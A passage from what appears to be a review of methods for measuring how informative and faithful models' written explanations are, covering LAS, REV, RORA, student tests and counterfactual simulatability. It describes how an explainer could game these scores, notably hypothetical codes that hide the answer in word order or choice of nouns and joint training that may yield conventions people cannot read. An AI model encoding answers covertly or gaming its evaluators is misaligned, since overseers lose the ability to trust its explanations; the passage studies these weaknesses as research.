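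Part of the disagreement must come from the study's design. No expert saw the same item twice, so the experts' value for an item is one person's success minus another's, and a difference between the two people can look like an effect of the explanation. The experts also matched the dataset's labels only about 70% of the time, a rate that Hase and colleagues note is similar to those in other efforts to relabel such data.

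Unlike the simulator, the experts were not trained on these explanations. They were better at predicting human answers, while the simulator was better at predicting ST-RA's, with an average difference of about 13 percentage points. The simulator may simply have learned ST-RA's answering habits. But a simulator trained on one explainer's texts can also learn that explainer's wording conventions, as a retrained classifier does in ROAR.

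In a second test, paid raters on Mechanical Turk scored explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations came from all four models and from people, and appeared in shuffled order. Hase and colleagues told the raters to give low scores to explanations that only repeated the answer. They then discarded responses from raters who had given high scores to explanations that plainly contradicted the answer, which left 902 responses.

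The best predictor of an explanation's rating was whether it leaked the answer, meaning that the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant, though small on a five-point scale. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) did not predict ratings well. For example, leaking SNLI explanations that corrected the simulator averaged 3.18, slightly below the 3.25 average for those that made no difference.

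People may not be wrong to prefer leaking explanations, since good explanations tend to leak. But because of this preference, their ratings won't reliably correct a score that rewards leakage. Hase and colleagues suggest that separating quality from leakage may require a highly controlled rating environment.

### Small groups and different simulators

Equal weighting gives the smaller group a large influence on each score. At a leakage rate of 97%, the SNLI test set has about 295 non-leaking human explanations, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. On the 950 CommonsenseQA items, a rate of 85% leaves about 140, each counting nearly six times as much. In the worked example, if the simulator got one more of the ten non-leaking items right with the explanation, LAS would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, and the raw gain from 0.35 to 0.36.

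The wide intervals for the rationalizing explainers on SNLI reflect this. On the development set, a second sample of about the same size, MT-RA scored 2.70 ± 8.59. Nearly ten thousand items were not enough to tell whether its explanations helped, because so few of the explanations counted as non-leaking.

The intervals also don't account for chance in training the models, because Hase and colleagues calculated them by resampling the test items. When they retrained everything with two more random seeds, MT-RE's score on SNLI changed from −15.83 to −5.55 and −4.66. MT-RA's score on CommonsenseQA was −1.31, 0.32 and 6.33 in the three runs. The overall ranking was more stable, and ST-RA came first among the four models every time.

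The type of simulator can also affect the score. Sia and colleagues object that a score based on a separate model can change when that model changes, even if the explanations and the explained model stay the same. In an appendix, Hase and colleagues report that when they replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another language model, the LAS of the human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69, although the explanations and labels were identical. The explanations appeared to help with T5 as the simulator, but the RoBERTa-Large result is consistent with no help at all.

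### Groups that depend on the explanations

The explanation determines which group an item falls into, so two explainers that cover the same items can have quite different groups. An explainer can also raise its score by moving items from one group to the other.

In the example with 90 leaking items, the explanation corrected the simulator on 36 of them. Suppose the explainer rewords the explanations for 10 of those 36 so that they no longer give away the answer by themselves, but the simulator can still work out the answer when it also sees the input. The simulator's predictions from the input alone, and from the input and explanation together, stay the same.

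| Group | Items | Right with explanation | Right from input alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 54 | 0.325 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 15 | 6 | 0.45 |
| All | 100 | 95 | 60 | 0.35 |

LAS rises from 0.15 to about 0.39, which is more than the raw gain. The increase would be deserved if the new wording replaced a stated answer with a reason that the simulator had to apply to the question, but wording that merely disguised the answer could produce the same increase.

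The marker also misclassifies some explanations by chance. If an explainer wrote the same sentence for every item, its explanations could not leak anything. But with three equally common answers, the explanation-only simulator would still guess right on about a third of the items, and those items would count as leaking.

Conversely, an explanation that states the wrong answer counts as non-leaking. One CommonsenseQA question asks when people buy more products, and the right answer is "economic boom". The human explanation, "being able to use", repeats the wording of another choice, and it misled the simulator whether or not the question was shown. Explanations like this lower the non-leaking group's score, so a negative score for that group may mean that an explainer sometimes states the wrong answer, not that it gives poor reasons.

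Hase and colleagues tested part of this problem by replacing the yes-or-no marker with the simulator's calibrated probability for the right answer given only the explanation, then sorting items by that probability into as few as 2 or as many as 100 groups. LAS typically changed by less than one point, and the ranking of methods almost always stayed the same, so the results don't depend much on the cutoff between leaking and non-leaking explanations. But every version relies on the same explanation-only simulator, so none would correct for leaked answers that this simulator can't detect.

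### Codes that need the input

An explanation such as "the second option" fully reveals the answer, but only to a reader who can see the list of options. If the explanation-only simulator doesn't see the options, it can only guess. Most of these explanations would then count as non-leaking, and the simulator that sees everything would predict the answer correctly every time.

Hase and colleagues describe the explanation-only prediction as one made with the whole input removed. Their released code blanks both the premise and the hypothesis for SNLI, but for CommonsenseQA it blanks only the question and leaves the three choices in their original order. The explanation-only simulator could therefore interpret a phrase like "the second option", so an explanation that used it to give away the answer would probably count as leaking. The script for the expert test identifies the same condition by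 a missing question, which suggests that the experts saw the choices too.

But a code can depend on the question instead. For example, an explainer could begin its explanation with the question's first noun if it chose the first option, the last noun if it chose the second, and no noun from the question if it chose the third. On SNLI, it could do the same with the premise. If the premise is "A dog chases a ball", a comment about the dog would mean entailment, a comment about the ball contradiction, and a comment about anything else neutral. A comment about a ball gives almost no indication of the label when the premise is hidden, but a simulator trained on thousands of such explanations together with their inputs could learn the rule.

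LAS would not penalise a perfect code of this kind. If the simulator is right 60% of the time from the input alone and always right with the code, the gain is 0.40. The explanation-only simulator guesses at random, so about a third of the items count as leaking and two-thirds as non-leaking. Because this grouping is random, the expected gain is 0.40 in both groups, and LAS is also 0.40. Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only test likewise did not detect the three-bit selector, because the selector's mask revealed nothing about the label without the visible value.

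The simulator also had little or no training on explanations alone, even though its predictions from them were used to detect leaks. Explanation-only predictions had a weight of 0.2 in its training on SNLI and zero on CommonsenseQA. Hase and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best combined accuracy on the input alone and the explanation alone, while keeping accuracy on both together within one point of the best. Still, a simulator with no training on explanations alone may miss leaks that a better-trained one would find.

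An explanation that only encodes the model's answer to one input would be useless for predicting its behavior on other inputs. *ALMANACS* (2023), a simulatability benchmark, tests explanations on held-out examples rather than the ones they explain.

### Training explainers against the simulator

Hase and colleagues also tried to train explainers to be both helpful and non-leaking. LAS counts right and wrong predictions, which doesn't give ordinary training a gradient to follow, so they used a substitute based on the simulator's probabilities. They describe it as a game between a task model, which predicts and explains, and a simulator. One round goes as follows:

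1. The task model predicts a label and writes an explanation.
2. The simulator predicts that label from the input and explanation together, and from the explanation alone.
3. The training program adjusts the simulator to make its predictions more accurate.
4. The program adjusts the task model so that its explanations make the first prediction more accurate and the explanation-only prediction less accurate.

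The explanations should increase

$$\alpha \log p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y \mid \hat e),$$

where $p$ is the simulator's probability for the model's output and $\alpha$ sets the balance between help and leakage. The task model also keeps learning from the correct labels and from human explanations. Only its explanations adapt to the simulator, so it can't improve its score by choosing answers that are easier to predict.

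"Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability" uses two methods to train through discrete words. One approximates the gradient, and the other, REINFORCE, uses the simulator's probabilities as a reward. REINFORCE was unstable, and MT-RA trained with it had a LAS score of −9.15 on CommonsenseQA. With the approximate gradient, the share of MT-RA's CommonsenseQA explanations that leaked the answer fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, and simulator accuracy fell from 92.31% to 87.68%.

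| Explainer and dataset | LAS before | LAS after |
|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 |
| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 | −6.32 |
| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 | 3.08 |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant, and it isn't convincing evidence that the game worked. Without the game, MT-RE scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI with the other two random seeds, both better than the −10.08 it scored with the game. The game was run with only one seed because of the resources it required, so its effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation between training runs.

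The objective has a problem that more runs wouldn't fix. The REINFORCE version uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, which makes the rewards easy to compare. Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$, the value for CommonsenseQA, and the simulator gives the model's output an average probability of 0.7 from the input alone and one-third from a random guess.

| Explanation | Probability with input | Probability from explanation alone | Reward |
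|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| States the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gives reasons that make the answer obvious | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Code readable only with the input | 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The penalty is too small to make restating the answer score lower than saying nothing useful. A larger penalty would change that, but it would lower the reward for explanations that give obvious reasons by the same amount. When $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so that both help and leakage count, the code has the highest reward in the table. Reasons that make sense only alongside the question could earn the same 0.73, so the objective allows good explanations but doesn't reward them more than a code.

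It is unknown whether the game produced such codes. The explanations became less like human ones, with MT-RA's BLEU score on SNLI falling from 19.41 to 16.61. The task model and simulator may have developed a convention of their own, or the sentences may simply have become worse. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that joint training may widen the gap between what models and people understand. Their tests with experts and paid raters used only explanations written without the game, so they can't show whether people could still follow the ones written with it.

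## Measuring what a text adds beyond the answer

The measures that followed LAS try to leave out the benefit of simply revealing the answer. An example from Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, is a convenient way to compare them. The question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the label is True. An explainer could write:

- **a restatement:** "The answer is True."
- **a paraphrase:** "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
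- **a reason that also names the answer:** "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." The text then ends with "The answer is True."

Only the last explanation contains anything beyond the question and its answer. A good measure should score it well above the other two. The measure should also give it about the same score as the facts alone, because naming the answer doesn't make the reason better or worse.

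### Comparison with an empty explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a vacuous one, a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. For the horse question, the vacuous sentence is the paraphrase. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

The comparison uses $\mathcal{V}$-information, the information that models from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can actually use. Ordinary mutual information wouldn't work here. Anyone who knows enough can answer the horse question without help, so no explanation adds information for a perfect reasoner. A limited model can still benefit from a reminder that people ride horses. The uncertainty that remains after reading the vacuous sentence $b$ is the log-loss of the best model in the family,

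$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid b) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[b](y)\right],$$

and the value of an explanation $r$ is how much it reduces that uncertainty. For a single explanation this gives

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y),$$

where the evaluator $g'$ reads only the vacuous sentence and $g$ reads the explanation as well. If the explanation raises the probability of the label from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A negative value means that the explanation points away from the label.

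Chen and colleagues trained both evaluators on human explanations and correct labels. As with EVAL-X, the evaluators never train on the explainer's own output.

The main test used ECQA, a set of detailed human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. These explanations scored 0.79 on average. A T5 model's explanations averaged 0.78 when it was given the correct answer, 0.58 when it chose an answer and then explained it, and 0.56 when it explained first. Crowdworkers who rated 230 examples ranked the four sources in the same order, while LAS reversed the last two.

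REV measures support for a label, whether or not the label is correct. For example, the reasoning that the language model LaMDA wrote before answering scored higher on average than GPT-3's (0.99 versus 0.92), even though LaMDA was right less often (59% versus 77%).

The vacuous sentence is an odd baseline because it already contains the answer. The evaluator is given this sentence without the question or the options, so it has to guess that the answer is "refrigerator" and not, say, "fresh". An explanation can therefore raise the score just by indicating which words are the answer.

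Results on QuaRTz, whose questions have two options each, suggest that this matters. Human explanations scored 1.39 on average. Since $\log g$ can't exceed zero, the baseline evaluator's average log-probability for the answer was at most −1.39, while a coin flip would give −0.69. The evaluator did worse than a coin flip when given a sentence that contained the answer, so an explanation could raise its score a lot by pointing the answer out.

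This may be why some near-restatements do well. A model repeated a question about what friends do plenty of when they get together to watch a film, added "fun" at the end, and scored 1.47. A similar restatement about a ball in motion scored only 0.09. Chen and colleagues also scored 250 sentences from a knowledge base that mention the right answer without explaining it. These averaged 0.26, well below the 1.14 for human explanations, but a useless sentence should score zero. "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car, nearly as much as the human explanation's 0.48.

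Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any explanation in their main comparisons. This is likely because an evaluator given both the question and the vacuous sentence can identify the new words, which are the answer.

### Editing out the words that reveal the answer

RORA, the measure that Jiang and colleagues propose, uses the question itself as the baseline, so repeating it gains nothing. They think of an explanation $R$ as a leaking part $R_L$ and a remainder, and want the usable information in the remainder,

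$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \setminus R_L \to y \mid x).$$

Sentences don't divide so neatly, so RORA approximates this in four steps:

1. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. Calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions on average, and flag the words above a threshold.
2. Train a language model to fill in the flagged words, given a label, the question and the rest of the explanation. Use it to write a version of every explanation for every possible label.
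3. Train an evaluator on all these versions, always with the original label as the target.
4. On unedited test explanations, subtract the log-probability that a question-only model gives the label from the log-probability that the evaluator gives it.

Jiang and colleagues chose a small classifier for step 1 because it is too weak to follow an argument and has to rely on shortcuts. In step 2, "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in one copy, while the target stays True. Across the two copies, the word gives no information about the label, so an evaluator that trusts it will often be wrong. A penalty from a technique called invariant risk minimization reinforces this:

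$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e} \left( \mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the loss of the evaluator $\Phi$ on the versions written for label $e$. The gradient is zero when changing the evaluator's confidence wouldn't improve its predictions on those versions. An evaluator that trusts the answer sentence would predict better if it were more confident where the sentence is right and less confident where it is wrong, so it receives a penalty.

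Blanking out the flagged words would be simpler but leaves clues, as the missing pixels do in ROAR. In pilot experiments, models could work out from the surrounding grammar that a hidden word was probably a negation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the horse example and others like it from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The third column gives RORA's score without steps 1 and 2 or the penalty.

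| Explanation | RORA | Without the correction | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Paraphrase | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Restatement | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

RORA comes close to the ideal. Without its correction, the restatement scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 a text would score for turning a coin-flip guess into certainty. The correction removes nearly all of the restatement's score and barely changes the score for the facts. REV scores the restatement highest and the facts lowest, and LAS scores the paraphrase above the facts.

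On ECQA, the human explanations scored 1.30 on RORA, the same explanations with the answer added scored 1.33, paraphrases scored 0.325 and restatements scored 0.025. The human explanations also scored well above the others on REV. Restatements scored −0.010 on REV, so naming the answer doesn't always raise the score, and the wording seems to matter.

The paraphrase scored 0.325 under RORA, which is higher than it should be and not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E, an older and noisier set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. Because the answers differ between questions, no fixed list of revealing words exists, and the correction may miss part of the leak. The same problem could inflate the score for human explanations. In one ECQA example, the question is which town is known for disco, and the human explanation includes statements that Rio de Janeiro is and that the other options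 aren't.

Jiang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate how much explanations from four language models added beyond the question and answer, which is what RORA and REV are both meant to measure. The explanations covered 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the raters, with GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. The uncorrected version also produces this order, so the agreement doesn't test the correction. For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV.

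The settings also affect the scores. Lowering the threshold in step 1 from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the paraphrase's score to about zero, and penalty weights above 100 pushed every score towards zero. Replacing the T5 evaluator with DeBERTa, another language model, raised the score for the facts from 0.115 to 0.381, but the facts still ranked well above the paraphrase and the restatement. Chen and colleagues likewise got different scores but the same ranking of explanation sources when they tried four evaluator architectures for REV.

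### Students that learn without the explanation at test time

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid having to detect leaks. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's answers, with explanations attached. The test then uses new inputs without explanations. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $\hat D$ the training examples without explanations and $\hat E$ the same examples with them, the value of the explanations is

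$$A(f_{S,\hat E}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat D}, f_T),$$

where $A$ is how often the student and teacher agree on the test inputs.

This should work for the horse question. During training the student already has the question and the teacher's answer, so the restatement and the paraphrase add nothing. The facts might help with other questions about people and animals, and naming the answer next to them does no harm. But a good reason for the answer to an unusual question could score zero because no question in the test set resembles it.

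Pruthi and colleagues tested only highlighted words and left comparisons of free-text explanations to future work. Their teacher classified film reviews, and each explainer highlighted a tenth of the words. The researchers also included a trivial code that highlights the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. In the table, the BERT student learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words. The LSTM student, which used an older type of network, learned to predict the highlights as an extra task.

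| Highlights | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The code badly misled the BERT student by directing its attention to the opening of every review. Anyone given the same highlights at test time could have read the answer from them. For the LSTM student, trivial explanations beat the no-explanation control by 6.3 points, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that they do not outperform it, and the paper doesn't mark the difference as significant. Random highlights also helped, so the gain probably came from having an extra task to learn, and random highlights are a better control than no highlights. Compared with random highlights, LIME added only 1.3 points for this student.

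Rankings of explainers also depended on the student, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across pairs of students and learning methods. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared the sufficiency of human highlights with how much a model benefited from being trained to attend to them. They found that highly informative highlights were not likely to help the model classify correctly, so a good fidelity score doesn't imply a good teaching score.

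Pruthi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between types of highlights when the students were human. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights and then guessed the model's output on 20 without them. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random ones.

### Training an explainer on the score

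None of the three papers trains an explainer on its own measure. The results above show that an explainer trained on REV could raise its score by repeating the question or by choosing sentences that make the answer phrase stand out. The evaluators are fixed, so the explainer could also search for wording that they misjudge, as Hsia and colleagues did with EVAL-X.

RORA trains a new evaluator on each explainer's texts, so the evaluator can learn a code that the small classifier misses. Suppose an explainer always gives the same kinds of facts, but states the longer one first when the answer is True and last when it is False. No word is more common with either label, and FastText, the classifier for StrategyQA, largely ignores word order, so it would have nothing to flag. A T5 evaluator can read word order. This attack is hypothetical, but on balanced yes-or-no questions it could score up to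 about 0.69, six times the score of the human facts.

An explainer can also raise its REV and RORA scores with true but irrelevant padding, meaning facts that help the evaluator answer the question but that the explained model never used. Neither score measures whether the facts are true. Pruthi and colleagues point out that, in their test, an explanation containing all the teacher's weights would allow perfect imitation, so they restrict explanations to forms that people can read. But readable free text could still list the teacher's verdicts on ten other reviews. That list would help the student without explaining the review it came with.

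*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimizes explanations so that a student imitates the teacher better on unexplained examples. The students improved, and the learned explanations were closer to the ones people would give, based on human annotations and a user study. At least on the three tasks it covers, optimization didn't produce a code that people can't read.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trains a model to explain known solutions. Part of the reward is the student's log-probability for the solution after reading the explanation. According to the paper, this alone can't distinguish step-by-step guidance from text that raises the probability without a logical path. The reward therefore includes a penalty for words that the student would find improbable given only the question and the explanation so far. For a long calculation, this penalty should discourage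 stating the result at the start. It would be less effective for a true-or-false question, where "True" is never very improbable, and it could also discourage including a useful fact that the student doesn't know.

The same kind of reward now appears in the training of reasoning models. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the log-probability of a reference answer given the model's reasoning. Unlike REV and RORA, which compare a similar quantity with a baseline, these rewards don't correct for leaks. The model reasons without access to the reference answer, so it can state the right answer only by working it out or guessing.

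### Leak detectors and language-model judges

More recent evaluations often handle leaks more bluntly. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much one model's written reasoning helps weaker models. As a robustness check, it removes the credit whenever a detector finds the answer in the part of the reasoning given to the weaker model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this check moved six of twelve models by three or more places in the ranking, so leaks can change which current models rank higher.

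In the horse example, this rule would give the facts no credit if the answer appeared beside them, just as it would give none to a bare restatement of the answer. The detector for mathematics problems looks for the correct answer in set phrases, such as a boxed final answer, so it could miss a leak that is worded differently.

Another approach is to have a language model rate the explanation. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation, uses Qwen3-235B to rate from 1 to 5 whether an explanation provides new knowledge beyond the claim it assesses. It rates separately how misleading and how readable the explanation is. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) separates twelve attributes, including informativeness, repetition and faithfulness. A judge that hasn't trained on an explainer's texts can't learn its code from them. But if the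 informativeness rating covers only new knowledge, an irrelevant fact can score as high as a reason.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over

Puli and colleagues proved their results on weak and strong detection for selected features and left open how to extend them to free text. They consider this extension important because highlights can't always explain an answer. Their example is a question about who won a ski event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after her debut in 2021" doesn't show the reasoning, but writing out that 2021 plus 3 is 2024 does.

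The definition of encoding is hard to apply to text. A direct translation would treat a sentence as a claim about the input, then check whether the explainer's decision to make the claim adds information beyond the claim being true. This could work for "The reviewer admired the cast", which is true of some reviews and false of others. But "People can ride horses" is true whatever the question is, so its truth can't distinguish one label from another. Any help it gave would come from the explainer's decision to mention it, so the test would count a useful background fact as encoding.

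Usable information avoids this difficulty by allowing for readers who don't already know the fact or haven't thought of it. The score then depends on the reader, and a better reader doesn't always make the score more accurate. If REV's baseline evaluator could always find the answer in the vacuous sentence, it would have no uncertainty left, so no explanation could score above zero and a restatement would score the same as the best possible reason.

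RORA guarantees that the evaluator ignores the features that differ between edited versions, but only if the evaluator is optimal on all of those versions at once. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks that the small classifier missed, and the evaluator would also ignore any part of a genuine reason that the editing changed by mistake.

In the student test, an explanation gives an ideal student no new information if the student could have written it from the input and the teacher's answer. This covers restatements, paraphrases and the trivial highlights, so nobody has to detect them separately. A high-scoring explanation still may not give the reason for the answer it accompanies, since a list of the teacher's other verdicts would also help an ideal student.

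## Testing explanations on inputs they were not written for

Pruthi and colleagues' student test takes the explanation away before testing the student, so restating the answer in the explanation doesn't help. Another test lets the simulator keep the explanation but changes the question. The simulator sees a model's answer to one input, reads the explanation of that answer, and predicts the model's answer to a different, related input, called a counterfactual or follow-up. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it makes these predictions accurate.

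Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023; not the Chen and colleagues who proposed REV) applied this test to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They tested explanations on inputs other than the ones they were written for, partly because of leakage. If an explanation already contains the answer that the simulator has to predict, the score isn't well defined.

### Precision and generality

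Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" It then answers "yes" to the follow-up "Can sparrows fly?" but "no" to the follow-up "Can penguins fly?" The eagles and penguins come from Chen and colleagues, while the sparrows and the model's answers are made up.

| Explanation | Inferred for sparrows | Inferred for penguins | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is yes." | nothing | nothing | undefined |
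| "All birds can fly." | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| "Eagles have wings large enough to lift their weight." | yes | no | 1 |

Let $h(x')$ be the answer that a reader infers for the follow-up $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-ups for which the explanation implies some answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname{avg}_{x' \neq x''}\,\alpha(x', x''),$$

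where the average runs over pairs of follow-ups in $C^*$ and $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. One choice of $\alpha$ is the share of content words that two questions have in common. "Sparrows fly" and "penguins fly" share one word out of three, so generality is 2/3 for the second and third explanations. The restatement has neither score, because it implies nothing about other birds.

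Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten follow-up questions for each explanation on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Human annotators judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, but said it wasn't hard to find pork belly there.

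Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not improve precision.

### The same answer again

The explanation "The answer is yes" doesn't mention penguins, but a simulator can still guess that the model will say "yes" again. If the model gives the same answer on 80% of follow-ups, a simulator that always guesses the same answer will be right 80% of the time without any explanation. A precision of 80% would then be no evidence that the explanation helped. Chen and colleagues measured precision only with explanations, so we can't tell from their figures how much the explanations contributed.

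They did check that precision falls for bad explanations. When they forced the model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. But a simulator that ignored the reasons and repeated whichever answer the explanation supported could produce a similar drop. On yes-or-no questions, if repeating the model's real answer is right 83.4% of the time, repeating the opposite answer is right 16.6% of the time.

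The explanation also affects which questions the simulator is tested on, because the follow-up questions are written to suit the explanation and precision is calculated only on those it settles. An explainer could therefore score well by making only safe claims. Measuring generality should reveal some of this, but a safe claim can still apply to many differently worded questions.

A better comparison gives a second simulator everything except the explanation. Let $x$ and $y$ be the original input and answer, $e$ the explanation, and $y'$ the model's answer to the follow-up $x'$. The gain is

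$$\mathrm{Acc}(y' \mid x, y, e, x') - \mathrm{Acc}(y' \mid x, y, x').$$

Both simulators are given the original answer, so an explanation that only restates it adds no information. LAS couldn't use a baseline that included the original answer because its simulator had to predict that answer. If accuracy is 80% without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is six percentage points.

Several papers from 2026 use this comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, uses it to compare a model's own written explanations with descriptions of which features mattered.

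### Eighteen models explain themselves

The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering medical records, employees, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each model made a binary prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. The follow-ups were 7,000 real cases that closely resembled the originals, differing in one or two features in most datasets. Because these cases were chosen from the data, the explanation couldn't influence them.

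Five other language models served as simulators. Explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Mayne and colleagues also report each gain as a share of the largest possible gain, which is 27.5 points for GPT-5.2. These shares ranged from 11% to 37%.

A simulator that knows the original answer may still fail to use the same-answer rule. Without explanations, the five simulators wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues say the explanations corrected a bias, but a text could do that without giving any reason for the model's answer. Suppose the model's answer stays the same on 80% of follow-ups, and a simulator wrongly predicts a change on 35% of those. Even if it catches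 every real change, it is right only 72% of the time. Any text that persuaded it always to expect the same answer would raise its accuracy to 80%.

Results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, suggest that this matters in practice. Mayne and colleagues report that it almost always chose the same class across a dataset, so simulators should have been able to predict nearly every follow-up answer by repeating the original one. Yet simulators that saw the original answer were right only 65.7% of the time, rising to 69.5% when they also saw the explanation. This gain doesn't show that the explanations were better than the rule of repeating the original answer, and it would be useful to report that rule's score too. The study did include follow-ups with different true labels, but this doesn't help when a model ignores the differences between them.

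A second control comes closer to isolating what the explanation adds. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. If any sensible text about the case would help, the replacement should help as much as the original.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
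|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did consistently better than those borrowed from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining two to four points are the part hardest to attribute to generic help. They probably understate what the explanations reveal, though, because some of the gain from borrowed explanations may reflect reasons the models share.

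The averages also hide failures. For each of the ten models listed, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalized gain of −30.4%, meaning simulators predicted better without them.

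### Different follow-ups and different readers

Hong and Roth (2026) tested how much the result depends on the choice of follow-ups in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on StrategyQA, then compared follow-ups written by language models with follow-ups made by systematic edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. People and two language-model judges predicted the models' answers with and without the explanations.

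Explanations helped both people and judges, but the gain varied with the type of edit and the judge. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 0.30 on average and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. When the follow-up included an extra fact, the stronger judge was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. The weaker judge's score is below chance for yes-or-no questions, but judges could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to guess.

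Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their two strongest simulators gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The gain therefore depends on the simulator as well as the explanation, just as REV and RORA scores depend on the evaluator.

Hong and Roth also measure how often the judge's predictions repeat the model's original answer. They calculate this rate separately for cases where that answer was wrong, since a judge that just repeats a mistake has probably learned little about the model.

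### Training a model's reasoning to be predictable

In 2023, Chen and colleagues suggested using a simulator's score as a training reward but left this to future work. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models with such a reward. (Peter Hase also led the work on LAS.) The explanation here is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One round works as follows:

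1. The model answers an original question, with reasoning, and a follow-up.
2. A simulator predicts the follow-up's answer from the original question, reasoning and answer. It also makes a baseline prediction without the reasoning.
3. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator gets the answer right.
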